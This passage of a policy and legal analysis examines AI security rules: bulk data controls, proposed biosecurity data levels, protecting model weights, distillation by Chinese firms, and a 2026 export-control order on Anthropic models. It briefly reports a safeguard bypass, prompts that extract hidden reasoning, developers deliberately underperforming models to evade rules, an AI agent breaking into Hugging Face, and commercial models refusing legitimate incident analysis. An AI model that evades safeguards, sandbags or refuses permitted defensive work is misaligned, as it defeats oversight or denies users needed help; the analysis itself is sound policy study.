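| Other human "'omic" data, such as measurements of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face images | 1,000 people |
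| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

The people must be US persons and the devices must be in the United States. Under the definition reproduced by CustomsMobile, the count includes all transactions between the same two parties over the preceding 12 months, so a company cannot avoid the rule by sending a Chinese partner 90 genomes a month. The rule also applies to encrypted and anonymised data, whereas the GDPR stops applying once nobody can reasonably identify the people. The rule covers some government-related data, such as locations around sensitive sites, in any amount.

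Above the thresholds, the rule bars American organisations from selling or licensing the data to the listed countries or covered persons. It also bars any covered transaction that gives those countries or persons access to bulk human 'omic data or to samples from which they could derive it. Sales to other foreign buyers are legal if the buyer agrees by contract not to resell the data to a covered person.

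Employment, supplier and investment agreements that involve other kinds of bulk data are legal if the organisation meets security requirements written by the federal cybersecurity agency. These include access controls and methods such as masking or encryption. An American company could, for example, employ an engineer in China to maintain a system holding 20,000 health records if these measures kept the engineer from reading the records in usable form.

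The rule also covers some models. In one of its examples, a company trains a chatbot on bulk health data that the chatbot can reveal in its answers, and licensing the chatbot to a covered person counts as a prohibited sale. American officials thus reached much the same view as the EDPB, that someone who can use a model may in effect hold its training data.

A threshold based on the number of people has the same practical advantages as a compute threshold. The rule also avoids the defect of the nationality ban in Case B, because it normally treats a Chinese student who lives in the United States as a US person. But it governs whom an organisation gives access to and does not require defences against hackers, since a theft is not a transaction. The threshold is also crude, because a hundred genomes fall below it even if they all come from one small community whose members are easy to identify.

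### Grading biological data by what a model could learn

A count of people cannot be used to identify the data that would make a model dangerous. The main proposal for identifying such data came out of a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers there endorsed data controls to keep AI from helping to make biological weapons. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for policymakers, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical version. Both papers propose tiers called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL).

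| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread, including to people | Only for users with an accredited identity |
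| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people more harmful | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | How altered viruses with pandemic potential become worse than known natural ones | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

The levels are unrelated to the similarly named laboratory safety levels. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would analyse the data inside a secured system without downloading them.

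Bloomfield and colleagues place the vast majority of biological data at BDL-0, where no restriction applies, because open data speed up discovery and let scientists check one another's results. Restrictions would cover only new data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write objective definitions, and scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. These safeguards respond to complaints about the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data. They also resemble the protections the US Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman*.

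There is some evidence that data controls would work. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of the BDL researchers trained Evo 2 further on data its developers had excluded, its predictions improved. This suggests that leaving data out protects little if anyone can download the data and put them back, which is an argument for controlling the data at the source.

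The same experiment shows the main weakness of a rule that covers only new data, which is that existing data stay public. The rule's effect depends on how much better future data are than what people can already download. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a National Academies report, explains that high-quality biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. Controls on rare new measurements could therefore be effective, but researchers would also miss those data the most.

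### Objections to the levels

The levels rest on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to an ability to acquire it. Some models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels cover. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the framework would need revision if models can generalise in this way. Before restricting a type of data, a regulator should ask for tests that train the same model with and without it.

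BDL-1 is the hardest level to justify. It covers sequences of viruses that infect plants, so many scientists would face logging and download limits for data that has little to do with human pandemics. The burden on each scientist would be small, but the benefit would probably be small too. BDL-4 is much easier to justify because it covers very few datasets and addresses a far more serious danger.

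The definitions are also vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", but they define every level above BDL-0 by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They leave the Board to turn this standard into precise lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until it does, two committees could classify the same dataset differently.

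Outbreaks are another difficulty because the data are both most dangerous and most useful then. A rule that requires a committee to meet before anyone can share measurements of a new variant would slow vaccine research. An exception to the rule should take effect automatically when a health authority declares an outbreak, and officials could decide afterwards whether to narrow it.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to bind every scientist, including those in private companies. This would close a gap, since present rules often cover only institutions with government grants. But under American law, a general ban on publishing one's own measurements is a prior restraint, which is usually harder to defend than a condition on a grant. The wider the rule reaches, the more evidence the government will need to defend it. Scientists abroad could also publish the same kind of data unless their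 governments adopt similar rules.

A milder approach would leave the data open and restrict what developers do with them. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biological questions a model refuses, sorts knowledge into three sets. Developers would exclude only the most dangerous set, a tiny share of biology, from training, and models would refuse to discuss it with general users. This burdens laboratory scientists much less, but it depends on every developer complying, including those who modify open-weight models. The approach may be enough for knowledge that is already public, but controlling unpublished measurements at the source should protect them better.

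### Dividing the dataset in Case C

Case C combines the genomes of 5,000 patients with measurements of how mutations change a virus's transmissibility. If the laboratory is in the EU, Article 32 applies to the genomes. A leak would do severe harm and would affect the patients' relatives, who share parts of their genomes. Encryption, strict access rights, logs and regular testing would be a sensible minimum, with the key that links codes to names kept on a separate system. The duty would still apply if the laboratory removed the names, because a genome can identify a patient. If the patients were American, the dataset would be fifty times the threshold in the US bulk data rule, and the laboratory could not give a covered person access to the genomes.

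Neither law protects the virus measurements, because they don't describe people. They would fall at BDL-3, or at BDL-4 if some of the variants spread better than known natural ones. But the Biosecurity Data Levels are only a proposal, so a regulator would need a new legal basis for protecting any measurements that export controls don't already cover. It should also compare the measurements with what other laboratories have published.

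The proposal covers only new data. If the laboratory took its measurements last year and has not published them, the proposal would exclude them even though a regulator could still protect them. It would be better to base the limit on whether the data have been published than on when they were collected.

Dividing the dataset into separate files for genomes and measurements is less restrictive and safer than a single rule that puts all of it under the strictest duty that applies to any part. The single rule therefore fails the necessity test. Suppose that 200 researchers use the dataset, of whom 180 need only the genomes, 15 only the measurements and 5 both. The single rule would require all 200 to undergo biosecurity screening and give them all access to the measurements. With separate files, only the 20 who need the measurements would be screened, and only they could leak them.

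The virus file and the patients' records have to be truly separate. The laboratory should check that the virus file contains no patient codes or sampling dates that could identify someone, and that notes in the patients' records do not repeat the virus results. The two files need separate accounts and administrators, because a hacker who took over a shared account would get both.

The five researchers who need both files might be studying whether some patients are more vulnerable to certain variants. Keeping the files completely separate would end their project and seriously harm research for little extra safety. They could instead combine the files inside a secured system that lets only checked results out. If they trained a model there, its weights would need checking before release, since the model might reproduce a patient's genome or predict more transmissible variants.

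If the virus started an outbreak, the regulator could open the measurements to vaccine researchers the same day without changing the protection of the genomes.

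## Checking that securing the weights would reduce the risk

Whether a duty to protect weights is suitable depends on whether an attacker who can't steal them could get the same capability another way. A terrorist group that fails to steal a model might download an equally capable one a few months later. A rival company might train its own model on the protected model's answers, hire away an engineer who knows how the developer built it, or wait until training such a model becomes cheap.

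A security mandate can be suitable even if attackers have another way to get what they would gain by stealing the weights. The court reached a similar conclusion about data retention in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The alternative makes the mandate unsuitable only if it is already available and gives attackers at least as much, because securing the weights would then change nothing. Otherwise, the alternative reduces the benefit of securing the weights, and the regulator has to estimate by how much.

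### The gap behind the frontier

The easiest alternative to theft is to download an open-weight model, so the regulator needs to know how far such models trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in overall ability on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects a research group's estimates of the gap in overall ability and in cyberattacks. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the gap using 17 benchmarks, some with published questions and some with secret ones. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have also tested open-weight models. AISI's results are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

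| Source | What the tests measured | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Overall ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattacks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | One Chinese model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyberattacks |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with published questions | 4 to 6 months |
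| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. In December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

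These figures probably understate how long protection can matter. They start from the day a closed model became public, but a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company finishes a model three months before release and an open-weight model catches up three months after, the weights are worth protecting for six months.

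The smaller gap on published questions may partly reflect developers training on similar material, so a regulator should give more weight to results on secret questions. None of the estimates covers biological weapons, the danger in Case A, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. It also doubts that those results predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

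Some models that anyone may download are hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a small group would have to rent them. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match frontier models within a year, so this obstacle doesn't last long. Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

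### Exempting models weaker than a downloadable one

The EU and the US have both written exemptions for models less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. The EU code of practice frees such models from its security commitment. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an export control, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The rule never operated, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it before companies had to comply (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

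The exemption builds the suitability test into the rule. Nobody has to argue in court that stealing the weights would gain a thief nothing, and the duty to secure a closed model lapses without new legislation when open-weight models overtake it. But whether the exemption works depends on how the models are compared.

A comparison of general ability can miss the danger. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall, but matched one from February 2026 on cyberattacks. It would be more worrying if a company trained a model on unusual laboratory data, so that it helped with pathogens far more than any downloadable model but scored below several of them on mathematics and coding. If "capabilities" means an average, that company would not have to protect the model. The American wording has a similar problem, since "powerful" can refer to training compute or to test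 results, and DeepSeek-V3 showed that the two can differ widely.

The choice of test can also reverse the result. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 on its index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. On the separate index that Raschka used, Fable 5.1 had at least matched Kimi's score. A developer in Anthropic's position could cite the first index to claim the exemption for Fable 5.1, and a regulator could cite the second to refuse it.

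Developers could game the comparison in other ways. A company that runs its own tests can prompt its model badly, so that it appears weaker than it is. It can also compare its finished model with an open-weight one, then improve its own with further training and never repeat the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's servers from 23 October, with a promise to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept that promise, but a rule that counted promised weights would let a company drop its security duty because another company had announced a release, even if that release never happened.

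A better exemption would compare the models separately for each danger named in the mandate's aim. It would require both models to be tested without their refusals, count only weights already online, and lapse when the closed model improves. The developer should have to prove that its model is inferior, since it has access to both models. A university with an obviously weaker model should need only a short statement with a few standard test results.

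Even a correct comparison shows only whether stealing the model would help someone misuse it, so the exemption should not remove duties to prevent tampering and data leaks.

### Distillation

Distillation gives a competitor some of a model's abilities without its weights. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model.

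On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They also acknowledged that distillation is common in legitimate work. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the methods described in the advisory include fraudulent accounts, resellers that hide where a request comes from, and prompts that get a model to write out its hidden reasoning. The agencies say DeepSeek's training cost of about $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way.

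The advisory says that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but does not say that Beijing directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne.

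Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts are anonymous, and both sides have an interest in their version and give no estimate of the effect's size. A better test would be whether the gap widens as American companies get better at blocking distillers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has predicted that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves. If the gap instead stays at three or four months, distillation was probably not the main cause of the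 narrowing.

For a security mandate, this dispute matters most when the feared actor is a rival company or state. Such an actor can collect millions of a model's answers and has the computers to train its own model on them, so securing the weights leaves a large part of the risk in place. Controls on access address distillation, such as checking who opens an account and limiting how much one customer can ask.

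These controls can also burden researchers. The agencies suggest that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. But a scientist who studies a model by sending it 100,000 questions looks much like a distiller, and a company that wrongly suspects the scientist may corrupt the study without anyone noticing. Openly blocking the account would be less harmful, because the scientist could object.

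A terrorist group is unlikely to distil a frontier model itself. Distillation helps it indirectly, by letting a company publish a comparable model sooner. But distillation copies only what appears in the original model's answers. If the company in Case A blocks dangerous biological questions on its own servers, its competitors will find it easier to copy the model's coding ability than its ability to help with pathogens. AsiaOne also notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

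### Know-how and the cost of training

A rival that never obtains the weights or the answers may still learn how the developer made the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It lists 44 ways for such insights to leak, in nine categories. Many need no hacking, because a short conversation, a few lines of code or a glance at a screen can reveal an insight. The experts consulted for the paper rated spying through people, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

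RAND defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each matched to the same class of attacker as the corresponding level for weights:

- **ISL1 and ISL2** consist mainly of basic security and good company practice, such as limiting information to those who need it.
- **ISL3** adds formal classification of documents, a programme against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers.
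- **ISL4 and ISL5** may require isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help.

The central idea is compartmentalization, meaning that few people know a whole technique and few computers hold it. RAND treats the ISL levels as an addition to weight security, because someone who steals the weights can also learn some of the methods behind them. A company may choose different levels for each, such as level 4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open which insights deserve protection.

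A regulator should be slow to require the upper levels of security. A company can lock away a file of weights, but know-how is in people's heads, so protecting it means restricting what scientists say to colleagues and where they travel. Such a rule would also have to prevent leaks through conference talks and published papers, which are how the field advances. The benefit depends on the attacker. A terrorist group cannot do much with a better training method because it would still have to train a model, but a state with its own data centres could save years.

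Even without leaks, the cost of training an equally capable model keeps falling. RAND reports that, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, matching the model in Case A would take 3×10^26 operations today, about 4×10^25 after two years, and less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after a little over three years. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

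*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, models how falling acquisition costs affect attempts to contain a dangerous capability. Each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth acquiring, and the authorities have to watch more of them. Controls can therefore weaken even if policy never changes. Measures that raise the cost of acquisition help for a limited period, which lasts longer if enforcement costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

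### What delay is worth

A security mandate can still be suitable if secrecy is bound to end, because people can use the delay to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which those with access to the best closed models can repair software before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Sytsma recommends using this time to strengthen defences further along the path to harm, especially controls on the scarce things an attacker needs besides the model. For a biological weapon, those might include synthetic DNA, whose sellers can screen their customers.

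Delaying attackers' access to a model does little good if defenders don't use the time to fix vulnerabilities, and fixes can be slow to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Commey considers whom the delay affects when a developer keeps a model with both harmful and protective uses to itself. Capable adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling, buying access or using a foreign release. Defenders, such as small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, also look for one but usually have fewer options. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait for something easy to use.

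The model gives capable adversaries and defenders each a rate, λ, at which they obtain a substitute. The average wait is 1/λ. In Commey's baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait about 1.05 years, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. The model also discounts the future at a rate ρ, so that access next year counts for less than access now. A group's total discounted access while the developer withholds the model is

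λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

With ρ at 0.35, the formula comes to about 2.09 years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders. Its value rises with λ, so withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

A group would find a substitute within t years with probability 1 − e^(−λt), so the capability that immediate release adds by then is e^(−λt) multiplied by the model's usefulness to that group. After one year, at the baseline rates and with equal usefulness, release adds 0.39 units of capability to capable adversaries, 0.50 to defenders, and almost a full unit to opportunistic attackers, who had practically no other route.

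The result can also reverse. If defenders find substitutes quickly (a rate of 1.5) and adversaries slowly (0.2), release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. It also reverses, by a smaller margin, if the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, even when adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders. Commey therefore does not conclude that developers should release their models, because the answer depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are, how much defenders do with the model, and how much it matters that nobody can recall published weights.

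To explore this, Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
| --- | --- |
| Immediate release of weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then public release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the assumed ranges and are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when Commey widened them. Its share also rose from 2.5% in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Nobody has measured the rates for adversaries or defenders, so a regulator can use the model to list what it has to find out, but not to calculate the right policy.

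Some evidence suggests that restrictions can slow defenders. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. Those models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This is a single incident, and the obstacle was a filter on hosted models, not security around their weights.

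That difference weakens Commey's argument as a case against a security mandate. A company can guard its weights closely and still let hospitals, software maintainers and researchers use the model through its servers. The mandate slows defenders mainly if it cuts off that access or keeps a company from publishing weights it would otherwise have released. A regulator can mostly avoid cutting off access by requiring secure storage without restricting who may use the model.

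Commey also calculates the chance that a head start lets defenders finish before adversaries find substitutes. If selected defenders put protection in place at a rate of 2.5 a year (an average of about five months) and adversaries find substitutes at the baseline rate, a representative defender has about a 70% chance of finishing first within a one-year window. With slow defenders (0.5 a year) and fast adversaries (4 a year), the chance is 11%, and even an unlimited window would not raise it above 11.1%. A regulator who justifies a mandate as giving defenders time should therefore be able to say what they will do with that time, and how quickly.

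### How much protection achieves in Cases A and B

The feared thief in Case A is a criminal or terrorist group without state backing. It can't train or distil a frontier model, so its only realistic alternative to theft is to wait for an equally helpful open-weight model. Suppose that a theft today would cause harm spread evenly over the next two years, and that such a model becomes public after six months. Effective protection would prevent only the first six months of harm, a quarter of the total, because the group could then use the public model.

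The fraction changes in proportion to the gap. Raschka's 93 days would lower it to about 13%, and a gap of ten months would raise it to about 42%. Because nobody has measured the gap for help with biological weapons, the regulator should give a range and replace it once tests of the best downloadable models are available.

Assuming that harm is spread evenly over time can overstate or understate the harm averted. Suppose the group needs a year of laboratory work before it can hurt anyone, and protection delays its access to the model by six months. If it needs the model's help from the first day, the harm starts in month 18 instead of month 12, and protection averts half the harm that would have occurred within the two years. If it can do the first six months of work without the model, protection averts nothing. An uplift study can provide evidence about where novices get stuck, and that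 evidence affects this estimate as well.

The two-year horizon also needs a reason. Over ten years, a six-month delay looks small, and the harm may just come later. Two years would be sensible if the government expected to have DNA screening or better vaccines by then, since those would reduce the harm from both the stolen model and the open-weight one.

Averting a quarter of a possible epidemic easily passes the suitability test. A quarter is less impressive when a regulator compares it with the burden, and the company can use it to argue against measures that take longer to build than the secret will last. A new data centre that opens in three years can't protect this model's advantage, though it might protect a later model's.

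Case B fails the suitability test because better models than the university consortium's are already online. Protecting the weights would neither delay nor prevent misuse, however skilled the thief. A court could therefore reject a rule that kept the 40 foreign doctoral students away from the weights, and it would not need to look for a milder measure first.

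## Looking for a less restrictive measure: export controls and the order of June 2026

A measure that passes the suitability test must also be necessary. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company switched off both models for everyone. Officials had several milder options, so the order is a useful case for working through the necessity test.

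### Comparing the alternatives

To test whether a measure is necessary, a reviewer lists the alternatives available to the government and rules out those that protect less. The measure fails the test if any remaining alternative burdens people less.

The list of less restrictive measures should contain only those that officials could have taken with the powers, staff and information they had at the time. It should also include combinations of measures, because a repaired filter and closer monitoring may together replace a ban when neither could alone.

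The hardest step is ruling out alternatives that protect too little, since hardly any protects exactly as well as the measure under review. Switching off a model prevents all misuse of it, while a filter that stops 99 attacks in 100 lets one through. If only perfect equivalents counted, every shutdown would be necessary. The reviewer should therefore decide how much protection the aim requires before looking at the alternatives, then keep all those that provide it. Lord Reed's wording in *Bank Mellat* roughly allows this approach. Suppose the aim is to ensure that a foreign spy gets no more help from one model than from others already on sale. A good filter could achieve that, and a shutdown would go further than the aim requires.

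The comparison must count the burden on everyone the measure affects. A shutdown harms the developer's customers as well as the developer. An identity check burdens the developer less but makes every user hand over personal documents. Duration also matters, because many users might prefer losing a model for three days to showing a passport for as long as they use it.

### How export control reaches a model

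The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on that number and the destination. Items that fall under the regulations but are not on the list mostly need no licence unless the buyer or the intended use is prohibited.

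Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, called a deemed export. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, for example, the law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents and recognised refugees do not count as foreign persons, but most students on visas do.

BIS can also notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These "is informed" letters are private and take effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a broader public rule. The method suits an emergency, but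 nobody outside the company can see the reasons or check whether its competitors received the same letter.

Two exclusions from the EAR matter most to researchers. The first covers published technology and software, meaning anything the public can get, for instance from a website, without restrictions on passing it on. The weights of an open-weight model are therefore normally free of export control. The second covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish the results and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A university loses this exclusion if it lets a sponsor veto publication, but it can let the sponsor check a draft for confidential information.

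The research exclusion covers what a project produces, not controlled material that someone brings into it. If a company lends a laboratory its secret source code, the laboratory still has to check who may see the code.

### Limits that courts rarely enforce

The Export Control Reform Act contains a rough proportionality test. Its *Statement of policy* (50 U.S.C. § 4811) commits the government to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy. It also limits controls to "only to the extent necessary" to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or to significantly further US foreign policy. According to the same section, controls imposed by the United States alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers widely offer the same item.

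Section 4817 adds a procedure for "emerging and foundational technologies", the category that Commerce invoked in June. Several government departments must first identify the technology together, considering its development abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. They must also give the public a chance to comment. Commerce can then impose controls, including interim ones by letter.

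These limits are hard to enforce. Section 4821 exempts export control from the ordinary American rules on public notice, comment and judicial review of agency decisions. In November 2026, BIS used this exemption to change a rule's dates without public consultation (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Section 4817 of the same Act separately requires a comment period, and the exemption does not obviously remove that requirement.

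Someone harmed by an export control can still sue on the grounds that the government violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statutory powers, but this standard is hard to meet. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington applied it in the case of a Chinese textile company that Commerce had blacklisted over alleged forced labour, and refused to suspend the listing. A company is therefore unlikely to win by proving that a milder measure would have worked, even though Congress told officials to do no more than necessary.

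### The listed control on weights

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, put model weights on the control list for the first time. Entry 4E091 covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

Companies had to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Two days before that, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the text of the rule was still in force, which left companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

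This lasted 18 months. On 19 November 2026 an interim rule formally removed 4E091 along with most of the 2025 framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the removal has already taken effect. The weights of the company in Case A, which has a closed model of 3×10^26 operations, are therefore no longer on the list. Commerce could still stop the company from sending them to a foreign partner by issuing a letter or adding a new entry.

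Although 4E091 was crude, it had advantages over a private letter. It applied to every developer, and each could read it and count its own training operations. It also controlled only the weights, so people abroad could keep using a model through its developer's servers.

The November rule covers a different kind of remote use, in which Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres outside China. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that will provide these companies with large amounts of computing. The threshold is a total processing performance, which measures the chips' combined computing power, of 12 million. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) described the aim as preventing companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions. Because the rule applies to the export of the chips, BIS did not have to argue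 that using a computer remotely is itself an export. Commerce had relied on a similar argument about models in June.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

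At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, the company needed an individual licence "until further notice" before transferring either model to another country or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The company was given 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that evening that Anthropic had cut off all customers.

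The letter did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. The government published no reasons, so the fullest version of its case comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarised his account three days later. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the problem was grave, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He presented the order as a reluctant last resort.

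Anthropic disagreed with nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, that other public models could do the same things, and that applying such a standard to the whole industry would halt all new releases. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

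On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick with questions much like those in a necessity test. They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

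The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate for these users, and that Fable 5 remained restricted. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that both models were back on 1 July.

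Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

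### Is access an export?

A person who queries Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. The order could apply to that person only if the answer, or the use of the model, amounted to a release of technology.

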